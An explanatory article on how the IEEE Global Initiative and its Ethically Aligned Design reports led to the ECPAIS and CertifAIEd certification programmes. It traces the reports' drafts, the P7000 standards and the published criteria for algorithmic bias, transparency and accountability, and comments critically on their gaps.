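# How the IEEE Global Initiative and Ethically Aligned Design led to the IEEE CertifAIEd certification

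## The Global Initiative and its three Ethically Aligned Design reports

IEEE CertifAIEd is the engineering association IEEE's certification programme for the ethics of AI systems. IEEE authorises independent assessors to check products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and it also certifies individual professionals. The programme grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative), a largely volunteer effort that IEEE launched in 2016, and out of the three reports its members wrote, titled *Ethically Aligned Design*.

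### IEEE, its standards arm and the Global Initiative

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body that had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries in 2019. Its standards body, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), develops technical standards, including Wi-Fi, through an open process in which companies and other interested parties work towards consensus. These standards have traditionally dealt with whether devices work together, do their job and are safe.

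IEEE SA also runs a looser programme, Industry Connections, for subjects where it is too early to write a standard. Organisations and individuals use it to develop their views on a new technology, and standards projects or related services may follow. The documents they publish are not standards. IEEE stated this in capitals in the first *Ethically Aligned Design* report and supplied the text "as is" and "with all faults".

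IEEE announced the Global Initiative in April 2016 as an Industry Connections programme, open to anyone working on the ethics of autonomous systems. The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* dates the work itself to 2015. The plan was for committees to propose standards projects and language for codes of conduct, with an executive committee steering them. The programme was originally called the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. By the end of 2016 its name included "Artificial Intelligence", but a year later the members had replaced that term with "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS, later AIS), because they found "AI" vague and wanted a term that covered both robotics and machine learning.

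Raja Chatila, who chaired the Global Initiative, was also a past president of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society, as the society noted in *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!* Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair and John C. Havens was executive director. Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, supported the Initiative from its launch. The First Edition's acknowledgements also single out Eileen Lach, formerly IEEE's general counsel and chief compliance officer, as a "strong catalyst" for the Initiative within IEEE. Lach reviewed both drafts in full while general counsel and later co-chaired the editing committee. The chief lawyer's support presumably mattered, given that IEEE attached two pages of disclaimers to the first draft.

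A co-chair of the General Principles committee described the early months in *Ethically Aligned Design*, an article on the robotics news site Robohub. The members met mostly by telephone, on a very demanding schedule, and gathered in person in The Hague at the end of August 2016. They published a report less than four months later.

### Two drafts and a final edition

IEEE published version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and version 2 in 2017, both as drafts for public discussion. The final text is called the First Edition, although it was the third report to appear.

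| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 December 2016 | December 2017 | 25 March 2019 |
| Contributors, by IEEE's count | over 100 | over 250 | over 1,000 |
| Contents | 8 sections | 13 sections | 11 chapters |
| Public comment | over 200 pages | over 300 pages | used the comments on both drafts |
| Status of the advice | candidate recommendations | candidate recommendations | recommendations |

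A separate committee wrote each section of the drafts. Version 1 had eight sections, which covered general principles, embedding values in machines, design methods, the safety of very capable future AI, personal data, autonomous weapons, economic and humanitarian issues, and law. Version 2 added five more, on affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion), classical ethics, policy, mixed reality, and well-being. According to the count IEEE published with version 2, the number of issues discussed rose from over 80 to over 120.

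The contributor figure for the First Edition is the least precise in the table. In that edition, IEEE refers to "hundreds of global experts" in one place and more than a thousand participants in another, while The Institute (2019), IEEE's member magazine, reports that thousands of experts gave feedback. These totals seem to mix authors, standards volunteers and people who sent in comments.

Sources also disagree about the month in which the First Edition appeared. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) gave April in *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), but the evidence for March is better. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre with several contributors to the report, wrote in *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), dated 25 March, that IEEE had launched the edition "today". IEEE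 SA's press list, *News & Events*, also puts the launch in March, and the slides that IEEE (2019) showed at a meeting in Switzerland on 26 March already include the First Edition among its initiatives.

IEEE invited comments on version 1 until 6 March 2017 and promised to publish them all. According to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2, the members had meant to accept or review each comment directly, but they received too many and responded to the general complaints instead. Commenters had asked for consistent definitions, so a new committee drafted a glossary. Many had also found the report rather "Western". The members agreed, since the first hundred of them came largely from North America and the European Union, and they recruited people from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel. They also set up the classical ethics committee, translated the summary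 into several languages and commissioned a report on AI ethics in the newer members' regions.

The Global Initiative planned a stricter process for the final edition. Committees would vote on every candidate recommendation under IEEE SA's consensus rules, and the book would probably be organized by theme instead of by committee. But the First Edition kept most of the old divisions, and IEEE's account of the process in that edition describes vetting within the community and a review but doesn't mention a vote. The reviewers considered whether the chapters agreed with one another, whether each was mature enough, and whether the text fitted IEEE's policy statements, as well as IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. IEEE then dropped the word "candidate". The Board of Governors of IEEE SA endorsed the book and offered it to governments, businesses and the public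 "for consideration and guidance", though its views remain those of its authors and are not official IEEE policy.

Policymakers had been reading the drafts for some time by then. According to IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration for its draft guidelines.

### How an entry works

In the drafts, each committee states issues, often as questions, and for each one explains the background, makes one or more candidate recommendations and lists further reading. "Candidate" meant that the members had not yet reached final agreement.

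In version 1, for example, the entry on transparency addresses how to ensure that these systems are transparent. Its background section defines a system as transparent if someone can discover how and why it made a particular decision or, for a robot, acted as it did. The committee then lists what five audiences need. Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing, or they will not trust it. Certifiers need to scrutinise its processes. Accident investigators need to reconstruct the internal process that led to an accident, and courts need evidence afterwards. The public needs enough openness to have confidence in technology as disruptive as driverless cars.

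The committee's candidate recommendation was to write new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", so that an outsider could objectively assess how far a system complied. It expected the way of providing transparency to differ by audience. Users of a care robot might have a why-did-you-do-that button that makes it explain its last action. A certification agency would get the underlying algorithms and the record of how the developers had verified them. For investigators, the system would securely store sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

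Few other entries come as close to something an assessor could use. Under education and awareness, the same committee recommended ethics education for the public, outreach through social media, and training for police officers, who might then give workshops on safe AI, just as they already lecture on public safety in schools. These recommendations may be worth following, but they don't set requirements for a particular product.

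### The eight General Principles

The First Edition has eight General Principles, which its authors meant to apply to every kind of autonomous and intelligent system, from care robots to chatbots. In plain words they are:

1. **Human rights.** People should build and run these systems so that they respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. **Well-being.** Makers should treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
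3. **Data agency.** Individuals should be able to reach their own data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness.** Makers and operators should provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
5. **Transparency.** It should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. **Accountability.** There should be an unambiguous rationale for every decision a system makes.
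7. **Awareness of misuse.** Makers should guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. **Competence.** Makers should specify the knowledge and skill that safe and effective operation takes, and operators should keep to it.

Version 1 had four principles: human benefit (which was mainly about human rights), responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. In version 2 the committee added well-being and recast three of the original headings as human rights, accountability and awareness of misuse. The First Edition added data agency, effectiveness and competence. Data agency was a natural addition, since personal data had had its own section since 2016. Effectiveness and competence are closer to ordinary engineering practice, as they concern whether a system works and whether the people running it know what they are doing.

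Some of the wording also changed in substance. Under version 2's accountability principle, designers and operators should be responsible and accountable. The First Edition's one-line principle instead calls for a rationale for decisions, which seems closer to a second transparency principle than to a rule about who answers for harm. The First Edition is also more absolute about misuse. Version 2 called for minimising the risks, while the First Edition calls for makers to guard against all of them. Nobody can demonstrate that they have done so, because nobody can list every potential misuse in advance. The principle is defensible as an aim, but a certifier would need something narrower.

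### The chapters that IEEE left out

The First Edition omitted sections that three committees had written for version 2, which IEEE attributed to "timing reasons". Peter Asaro led the committee on autonomous weapons, Monique Morrow and Jay Iorio led the one on extended reality (previously "mixed reality"), and Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah led the one on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that would match or surpass human abilities across most domains. The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

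Two of these were not new. The weapons committee had published eleven issues in version 1, including the lack of any standards for verifying the design of such weapons, and had called for meaningful human control and for audit trails to guarantee accountability. The committee on general intelligence had warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable, and that developers may find it hard to add safety later. If the reviews were slow, timing may well be the whole explanation. But a review that weighed IEEE's neutrality and its existing policy statements would plausibly take longest on a subject like weapons. IEEE did not link those criteria to any particular chapter.

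### The P7000 series

The Global Initiative's other main output was a set of proposals for standards. Its members could recommend projects to IEEE based on their committee work. An IEEE technical society supported each approved project, and a working group open to anyone drafted the text. These projects form the P7000 series. The "P" marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a standard. IEEE described the series as the first in IEEE SA's history to focus explicitly on the societal and ethical issues of a field of technology.

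The number of standards projects grew from three when version 1 appeared to eleven by version 2 and fourteen by the First Edition. By the end of 2017 the working groups had more than 400 members, compared with about 250 in the Initiative itself. The subjects range from student data and fail-safe design to "nudging", in which a machine is designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The first project, P7000, sets out a process for identifying and addressing ethical concerns while engineers design a system. IEEE launched the finished standard in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021).

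P7001, on transparency, led most directly from report to standard. According to the standard's text, as quoted on the reseller en-standard.eu's page *IEEE 7001-2021 IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, the working group came directly from a recommendation in the General Principles section of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE still describes the standard's contents as "measurable, testable levels of transparency", the phrase from the 2016 draft. IEEE (2022) published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 in March 2022, and it is active.

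P7003, on algorithmic bias, took longer. The committee on embedding values had raised bias in version 1, although none of the eight principles names it. One of the committee's examples was a system that assumes all humans have two arms and so may fail to detect a person who is missing one. Ansgar Koene, who had been a senior research fellow at the research institute Horizon, chaired the P7003 working group. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 [sic] Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* called the project a seven-year journey. IEEE approved the standard in December 2024, published it on 24 January 2025 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2025). The standard covers how to choose validation data for detecting bias, how to set and communicate the limits within which developers have validated an algorithm, and how to keep users from misreading the algorithm's output, for instance by mistaking correlation for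 causation.

When the First Edition came out, all fourteen projects were still under development, and IEEE had already started its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), the forerunner of CertifAIEd. The people who wrote the first certification criteria could draw on principles and draft standards, but not on any finished standard from the series.

### The Global Initiative after 2019

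The Global Initiative is still an Industry Connections activity. In 2023 its executive committee agreed on a new phase, which IEEE calls Global Initiative 2.0, to focus on generative AI and large language models. Its members want governance to move from mitigating risks towards a "Safety First Principle" that developers build in from the start, and they planned a report arguing for this. They also set out to explore another family of standards for generative AI, prepare toolkits for particular industries and government sectors, form a community of "AI Safety Champions", and make the existing 7000 series better known. Work on well-being has continued in a separate Industry Connections group, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which draws on the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* and on IEEE 7010-2020, the recommended practice produced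 by project P7010.

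## The decision to certify, and what to certify

The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* called for an independent international body to certify that AI products met ethical criteria, both when they came into use and afterwards. IEEE took up the idea of certification in a different form in October 2018, when it launched ECPAIS, a voluntary programme on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias.

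### Certification in the three reports

Two committees raised certification in version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The committee on embedding values wanted designers to build a community's norms into a system and outsiders to evaluate the result. It found "no agreed-upon method, process, or standards for validating and certifying" that a system follows the norms people want it to. The committee thought machine learning made this harder, because even the designers and programmers can't guarantee that the final system is reliable, effective and in line with the intended values.

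The committee recommended that regulators, together with users, developers and designers, define a minimum level of compliance with those values. A third party would have to be able to check that a system met this level before anyone deployed it. The committee also wanted criteria for calling a system trustworthy, which would depend on the system's task and be stricter where its users were more vulnerable.

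The committee on design methods was more concerned with consumers and the gap between how companies market AI products and how the products perform. Cars could already download new parking software, and no independent reviewer set limits on its use. Makers of companion robots such as Jibo might promise that the robot would watch a buyer's children, but no independent organisation could give it a seal of approval or restrict it. The committee asked for a certification scheme in which independent assessors would establish that a technology was "safe and ethically sound". It also wanted an internationally coordinated body to oversee whether products met ethical criteria when deployed, and to consider how they later changed and interacted with other products.

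The committee cited *An FDA for Algorithms*, an article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, as a starting point. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and Tutt proposed a similar agency for algorithms. In the committee's summary, the agency would help develop standards for performance, design and liability, make sure that interested parties talked to one another, and ensure that technologies entered the market when they were deemed safe. Such an agency would need the legal power to keep products off the market. Tutt had a national agency in mind. An international body would have this power only if governments granted it, and the committee did not discuss how that might happen.

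In version 2, IEEE said it hoped the report would inspire standards and certification programmes to accompany them. The First Edition repeated the 2016 call, but IEEE's committee on design methods moved Tutt's article to the reading list and now wanted a body "akin to ISO" that would also have a certification process. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is an odd model for this, since it writes standards but leaves certification to others and has no power to ban products.

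A note in the First Edition's opening chapter is closer to the original idea. It calls for qualified agencies to certify AI systems before deployment, "with participation or control of public authorities", as happens with other technical systems. The note then introduces ECPAIS as if it were an example. Public authorities participated in ECPAIS but didn't control it, and no developer needed its approval to deploy a system.

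### How a certificate differs from a standard

A standard is a document that sets requirements or recommends a way of working. A company can follow one without anybody checking. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular product, process or person met stated requirements at the time of the assessment. The checking is called conformity assessment. A maker can do it alone and declare the result, but for certification an independent assessor normally does it.

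For example, in version 1, the General Principles committee expected designers to use a transparency standard to assess their own systems during development. Even if a company did this well, customers would have to take its word for it. To offer a certificate, someone also has to decide what evidence is enough, who is competent to judge it, which version of the software the certificate covers, how long it lasts and when to withdraw it. The last three are especially hard to settle for AI, because a developer may retrain or update a system soon after the assessment. The downloaded parking software was an early case of this problem.

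Some standards consist largely of advice, which makes it hard for a certifier to decide whether something passes or fails. A certification programme can also have its own criteria that aren't based on a finished standard, and IEEE chose this approach for ECPAIS. Karachalios, the head of IEEE SA, said the programme complemented the P7000 projects.

### A regulator, standards alone or a voluntary mark

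IEEE had roughly three options: press governments to set up a regulator, confine itself to standards, or offer a mark that companies could choose to apply for. Neither the reports nor the launch announcement compares these options, but *Ethically Aligned Design* contains many of the arguments.

The main argument for **a public regulator** is that it can force unwilling companies to be assessed. In version 1, the General Principles committee recommended regulatory bodies to oversee assurance and the investigation of accidents. The committee on design methods described a milder use of public power, in which a bank that couldn't explain its loan decisions to customers would lose access to some government licences and benefits. In the First Edition, the committee said that biomedical, civil and aerospace engineering routinely combine oversight with commercial protection, so outside scrutiny need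 not expose companies' trade secrets.

But IEEE could only recommend a regulator, not create one. Legislation takes time and usually applies in only one jurisdiction, and the economics committee for version 1 listed as a separate issue that any AI policy might slow innovation. A regulator would also have needed the certification method, which didn't yet exist, so someone had to work on criteria in any case.

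Publishing standards alone would have been the natural choice for IEEE SA, since writing them is its ordinary business. Anyone can join a working group, and a regulator or court can later refer to the finished standard. But standards are slow to write (the one on algorithmic bias took seven years), and the public can't tell which companies follow them.

A voluntary mark needs no legislation, so IEEE could start immediately. It could also revise the criteria as it learned, and give careful companies something to show their customers. But the companies most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to apply. The owner of a mark also wants companies to use it, which is a reason not to make the criteria too hard to meet. And IEEE would be recommending certification while building its own certification programme, which would make it harder to stay neutral, as it wished to.

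These options are compatible, because a voluntary programme can produce criteria that a regulator later adopts. I think this is the best argument for starting with a voluntary programme.

### The launch of ECPAIS

IEEE announced ECPAIS on 1 October 2018 as one of the world's first programmes to create a certification process and marks for AI systems. Its executive committee was to meet for the first time that autumn and begin developing criteria and procedures in 2019. Companies could join the programme at launch but couldn't yet apply for a certificate.

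The First Edition, which appeared almost six months later, lists ECPAIS among the programmes that the Global Initiative inspired. That is plausible, but the founders had only the two drafts, so the finished book could not have inspired it. Certification was also somewhat outside the Initiative's usual work, since IEEE names only the reports and ideas for standards projects as its primary outputs.

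Karachalios supported the programme because consumers and citizens increasingly expected technology to conform to ethical principles as well as to work, and because certification would help people realise the value of AI. IEEE added on the programme's web page that products such as smart homes, companion robots and autonomous vehicles "desperately need" a visible sign of whether a recognised body of experts considers them "safe" or "trusted".

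IEEE was less clear about what it would certify. The launch announcement said organisations would seek certified products, systems and services. The web page and the back of the First Edition said they would instead seek certificates for the processes around those products. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A process certificate might show that the company tested the software for bias, recorded the results and made someone responsible for acting on them. A product certificate would have to support a claim about how the software treats applicants. Good processes make good results more likely, but a buyer could easily mistake a process certificate for a product certificate.

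### The founding members and the chair

Three of the programme's eight founding members were public bodies: the City of Vienna, the Finnish city of Espoo and Finland's Ministry of Finance. The other five were Accenture, Combient, Saidot.ai, Vega Systems and VERSES. None of the eight was a consumer organisation, trade union or civil liberties group. IEEE stressed the value of public and private organisations working together. Public bodies had good reason to want a certification mark because they buy AI systems and have to answer to citizens for how they use them. Vienna later took part in a trial.

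IEEE described participation as open to all interested entities and welcomed individuals too on its web page. But the same page listed corporate membership of IEEE SA as a condition, whereas the Global Initiative had been open to anyone. Participants also had to complete the process by 31 March 2019 to keep their rights in the programme, which left six days for anyone who first read about ECPAIS in the First Edition.

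Meeri Haataja chaired both ECPAIS and the ethics working group of the Finnish government's AI programme, and presented ECPAIS as a way to share Finland's and Europe's push for certifiably ethical AI more widely. IEEE mentioned both positions in the announcement, but not that Haataja was also a co-founder and the chief executive of Saidot, a Finnish start-up that helps organisations with responsible AI and the first company on the list of founding members.

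This was a conflict of interest, but a common one in standards work, because the people who know a subject best often sell something related to it. Demanding criteria could create customers for a company like Saidot, and knowing the criteria early would give it an advantage. This doesn't mean that Haataja acted improperly. Other members could object while the group wrote the criteria, and the risk would be greater if a company with a stake in the result also assessed products. IEEE could have addressed part of the problem by disclosing the connection at the outset.

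### The choice of three topics

ECPAIS began with transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. The table compares these topics with the General Principles before and after the launch.

| Subject | Principle in version 2 (2017) | ECPAIS topic at launch (2018) | Principle in the First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
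| Algorithmic bias | No | Yes | No |
| Human rights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Well-being | Yes | No | Yes |
| Awareness of misuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data agency | No | No | Yes |
| Effectiveness | No | No | Yes |
| Competence | No | No | Yes |

Karachalios called the three topics a "critical enabler" for getting value from AI. IEEE also noted that they would be central themes at AI Forum 2018, a European ministerial conference in Helsinki, where it was due to join a discussion of algorithmic transparency. But IEEE did not explain in the announcement or on the programme page why it chose these topics over human rights or well-being.

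IEEE likely chose what to certify partly for practical reasons. It already had standards projects on transparency and bias. An assessor can ask for test results broken down by group, or for the name of the person responsible for a decision. Human rights are harder to turn into a checklist. In the First Edition, the General Principles committee concedes that coding them directly into AI systems may be "difficult or impossible", and recommends making them part of a risk assessment. Well-being depends on what happens to people after a system comes into use. The First Edition proposes measures of it that cover psychological, social, economic and environmental factors, few of which are visible in a developer's files.

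Certifying for bias also covers part of the human rights principle. Version 1 lists conventions on discrimination against women, racial discrimination and the rights of people with disabilities among the relevant treaties. The embedding values committee gave the example of face recognition trained only on white faces, which might fail for everyone else. Bias was a sensible topic for a certificate even though it had no principle of its own. But a system can treat every group equally and still violate other rights. For example, a city could run an intrusive surveillance system that was well documented, had a clearly responsible operator and worked equally well on all faces.

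Safety is a more surprising omission from the three topics, given how IEEE promoted the programme. Haataja said that the marks should signal "high levels of reliability and safety" to the public, and the web page described products that experts deem safe. In *IEEE Program Tackles Challenges of Ethics in Automation*, a news report on the launch, Smith wrote that the programme would develop standards for reliability and safety. If a journalist thought that the programme covered safety, a shopper who saw a mark on a box probably would too.

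### How far ECPAIS met the 2016 call

ECPAIS met some of the requirements that the committee on design methods had set out. IEEE works internationally, doesn't depend on any single AI developer, and had committed itself to writing the criteria that were missing in 2016. ECPAIS was less independent of the industry as a whole, since most of its founding members were companies and its chair ran one of them.

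The larger gap is in authority. The 2016 committee wanted a body that could oversee products and place limits on them, including after deployment. The owner of a voluntary mark can refuse or withdraw a certificate but can't stop the company from selling the product. The three topics also would not have settled the committee's own example of the companion robot. A certificate might show that the robot's decisions were explainable, that someone was responsible for them and that it worked equally well for different children, but parents would still not know whether it was safe to leave a child with it.

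The Global Initiative doesn't seem to have considered the matter settled. In the First Edition, months after the launch, the committee still wrote that no organisation could issue an independent seal of approval for such a robot, and asked for an international body. The members may have just kept the old wording, but it was still correct, because ECPAIS had no certificates to offer yet and its members had only begun to work out what an assessor should check.

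## Turning an ethical principle into criteria an assessor can check

IEEE had small groups of volunteer experts write the criteria, with one group for each topic. Each group mapped the factors that help or hinder an ethical quality, such as transparency, then wrote requirements for every factor and listed the evidence an assessor should ask for. IEEE has published the top level of each set of criteria in what it calls an ontological specification, a structured account of a field's concepts and how they relate.

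### The expert groups and their method

Ansgar Koene chaired both the bias group and the working group for the bias standard P7003. According to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*, the bias group had ten members from fields such as law, computer science and auditing, and invited other experts where it found gaps. The *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) lists 17 people in the transparency group under Nell Watson, and the *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) lists nine in the accountability group under Ozlem Ulgen. Several people belonged to more than one group.

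Ali Hessami was the technical editor of all three groups. Hessami was already vice chair of ECPAIS when the First Edition came out, and also used the title of process architect in the workshop slides *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (2024). The specifications share a structure and whole passages of text, probably because they had the same editor.

According to IEEE's bias specification, the bias group held 16 "ideas capture" workshops, in which it developed a diagram of the factors that influence bias. IEEE gives the same number for the accountability group in almost the same words, and the bias specification describes the diagram as showing influences on "ethical accountability". Someone evidently copied the paragraph and may have copied the number with it.

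The diagrams contain drivers, which help an ethical quality arise in a system, and inhibitors, which work against it. IEEE included inhibitors because problems with staffing, management, technology and cultural change can defeat good intentions. Each factor has more specific factors under it. The full set of criteria for a topic, called a criteria suite, has three levels of detail for bias and transparency and two for accountability.

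IEEE describes the criteria as "independently developed" rather than as derived from the General Principles. It lists *Ethically Aligned Design* among the outside frameworks that the groups consulted to check the criteria's coverage and quality, along with the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). P7003 isn't on the bias group's list, although Koene chaired both efforts.

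### From a factor to a requirement

For each factor, the group wrote one or more ethical foundational requirements (EFRs). An EFR is a single requirement for which a responsible party must supply evidence. It is either normative (mandatory) or instructive (recommended). All the published EFRs are normative except two under transparency, which are about simulating and modelling how a system will operate.

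IEEE also names the duty holders for each EFR, the parties who must meet it:

- **Developers** design and build a component or a system.
- **Integrators** combine components into a complete system and usually answer for the certification of the whole.
- **Operators** use the system to deliver a service.
- **Maintainers** monitor, repair and upgrade it.
- **Regulators** enforce laws and standards.

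One organisation can have several of these roles. End users have no duties, but IEEE names regulators as duty holders for every transparency requirement, including the one to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. This is odd, because a voluntary programme can't impose duties on regulators.

An assessment begins with a risk profile of the product, which determines how many EFRs apply. A low-impact system must meet the smallest set, a medium-impact system must meet a larger one, and a system that could plausibly harm people's health, safety or well-being must meet them all.

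How this works in practice is unclear from the published tables. IEEE marks every bias and accountability requirement as high impact and every transparency requirement as low impact. Taken literally, these labels mean a low-impact system must meet all the published requirements on transparency and none of those on bias. The more detailed levels may contain bias requirements for low-impact systems, or the groups may have used the labels differently.

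To judge the evidence, the assessor looks for critical findings under the mandatory requirements and gives an overall score from 1 to 5, which combines the results for the more detailed goals under each factor. A score of 3 means the organisation "meets baseline requirements" and is normally enough to pass, although a riskier element may need a higher score.

### A worked example on bias

The embedding values committee raised built-in bias as an issue in version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE acknowledged there that designers can easily build biases into a system unintentionally, and that these biases can come from their own values. The committee recommended raising awareness of the sources of bias, doing more research, and including members of groups that the system might disadvantage in the design process. It called the effects of bias on users and society an open research question.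 A developer could follow all this advice without knowing what to show an assessor.

The bias group began with a definition of algorithmic bias, which IEEE describes as automated recommendations and predictions that "disproportionately favor a stakeholder entity over another". Such bias can be negative, for instance if it unfairly keeps people out of education or jobs, or positive, if developers deliberately weight a system to make its results fairer. According to a note to the definitions, removing all bias is impossible because every input correlates at least slightly with a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers also have to balance conflicting aims, such as equal accuracy across groups and equal rates of false positives. The criteria therefore focus on keeping bias within acceptable limits.

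The group identified six drivers and one inhibitor. The table gives one requirement and one piece of evidence for each, in shortened form.

| Factor | What the organisation must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance (driver) | Show the intent and ability to keep bias at an appropriate level | A chart of who is accountable |
| Clarity of operation (driver) | Set an accepted performance threshold | Test results and audit reports |
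| Context alignment (driver) | Retune and retest a system before moving it to a new context | Test results on local data |
| Justified use of protected characteristics (driver) | Explain which ones the system uses and why | A written justification |
| Monitoring of behaviour (driver) | Track outcomes and plan when to intervene | Triggers for intervention, with reasons for the bias thresholds |
| Maintaining an acceptable bias profile (driver) | Have trained staff who can identify and respond to bias | Performance before and after a correction |
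| Lack of process transparency (inhibitor) | Not use secrecy to block investigations into bias | A procedure for handling requests for access |

The driver on protected characteristics is much more specific than the general advice the group started with. The law often forbids using these characteristics to treat groups differently, but some uses are legitimate. A medical system may need to recommend different procedures for men and women. A developer may also need data on sex or race to detect discrimination that arises through other, correlated data.

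The organisation must identify the protected characteristics that the system uses, and explain their purpose and why this is appropriate in context. It must also provide evidence that it explored alternatives, and explain why using the characteristics was the best way to proceed. The requirement is mandatory, and the duty holders are the developer, integrator, operator and maintainer. As evidence, they must supply a list of the characteristics, a reasoned case that their use is appropriate and proportionate, and an account of what would probably happen without them.

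Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company finds that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which women take more often than men. It uses data on applicants' sex to measure and correct this effect. The company would list sex as a protected characteristic and describe this purpose. It might explain that when it tried removing career breaks from the data, the tool instead marked people down for having fewer years of experience. It would add that without data on sex, nobody would notice if women began to drop down the rankings. The software company is the developer and the employer who uses the tool is the operator, so both have to meet the requirement. The assessor would then score the case from 1 to 5.

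This is much easier to check than a call for awareness, but there are gaps. The requirement includes evidence that the company explored alternatives, but the list of evidence doesn't mention them, so an assessor who worked only from the list could miss this step. A company that collected no data on sex would also have almost nothing to justify, even though its tool might still discriminate through career breaks. The assessor would have to catch this under another driver, such as clarity of operation, which includes a duty to look for potential systemic biases.

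### Transparency and accountability

IEEE lists six drivers and three inhibitors for transparency, and five drivers and three inhibitors for accountability. Both suites share the drivers on governance and clarity of operation with the bias suite. Transparency adds users' awareness that they are dealing with an AI system, confidence in how the system behaves, and control and feedback for users. Its inhibitors are hiding a system's side effects, fear of liability, and the protection of trade secrets. Accountability adds human oversight, and its inhibitors are errors, poor records, and "rubber stamping", or doing the minimum to look ethical.

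The transparency suite is the clearest example of how a principle became criteria. The First Edition states the principle in one sentence: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." Under the suite's criteria, users must be able to opt out and to challenge a decision. The organisation must publish a summary of the design, log the outcome for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit. It must not use trade secrets to justify avoiding transparency. An assessor can check most of these requirements, and some of them protect people in ways the principle doesn't mention.

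But the published transparency criteria don't require that anyone be able to find out why the system made a particular decision. A log records the system's inputs and outputs, so a rejected job applicant could learn from it that the tool had ranked them 212th, but not why. The closest match is in the accountability suite, where IEEE lists tools for explaining the system as evidence of human oversight. A company seeking a certificate for transparency alone could therefore meet the published criteria without meeting the principle. The drafters may have thought that explaining every decision would be too hard for complex machine learning systems, but they don't say so.

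The criteria also cover different audiences, such as accident investigators and courts, less fully than *Ethically Aligned Design* did. The transparency suite deals mostly with users and auditors.

Some of the drafting is rough. Under "fear of liability", one requirement reads "presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", while the matching evidence is an absence of such cases. The group presumably meant absence. Even so, a lack of lawsuits is weak evidence, since a company that hides its methods well may never be sued.

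### Profiling

The published suites are general. IEEE expects to adapt them to the needs, terminology and priorities of a particular sector, culture or application, and calls this profiling. Hessami gives healthcare, mobility and financial services as examples of sectors, each of which would draw on all the suites. (The risk profile at the start of an assessment is a separate exercise.)

A profile for hiring software might name the characteristics that employment law protects in a given country, replace "end users" with applicants and recruiters, and specify which stages of recruitment a company has to test. This would remove much of the vagueness in the general criteria. Using profiles also saves work, because the experts can write the general suite once and then adjust it.

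However, two certificates on the same topic could mean different things. A profile for one sector might be stricter than one for another, and a profile adapted to a culture could weaken a requirement that people in that culture find inconvenient. Whoever writes the profile therefore has a lot of influence over what the certificate is worth.

### Outcomes, documents and judgement

The bias criteria are mainly about how an organisation is run. Of the 28 kinds of evidence they list, only about a quarter concern how the system behaves, such as test results on local data. Most of the rest are charts, plans, procedures, contracts and written justifications.

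Test results show how a system behaves at one moment, but IEEE notes that most algorithmic systems keep changing through further training and optimisation. An assessor who checked only the results would therefore learn little about how the system will behave a year later. Some biases also appear only once people use the system, and a company with trained staff, a monitoring process and a plan for intervening is more likely to find and correct them.

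However, the published criteria leave the organisation to choose and justify its own limit on how biased a system may be. In the hiring example, the company might decide to intervene only if the tool shortlisted men at twice the rate of women. An assessor could reject the justification, but would have no published figure to cite in support. A universal limit would be hard to defend because the right measure of bias depends on the context. A sector profile could set one more easily.

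The criteria leave so much to the assessor's judgment that two competent assessors could easily score the same file differently. Resources must be "sufficient", thresholds need "clear justification", and information for users should be "reasonable and proportionate". IEEE also doesn't explain how an organisation that "sustains" the baseline (4 points) differs from one that "meets" it (3 points). The scoring scale and pass mark can vary from one EFR to another.

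Some of the evidence also favours organisations that are good at presenting themselves. The bias group included an organisation's reputation and goodwill under governance, and counted taking part in industry initiatives as evidence. A large company could do well on this while a careful start-up had little to show. The accountability group saw the danger and made rubber stamping an inhibitor, but its evidence against rubber stamping includes annual reports, board minutes and a register of ethical issues, all of which a company can produce while doing the minimum.

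### What IEEE published, and with what authority

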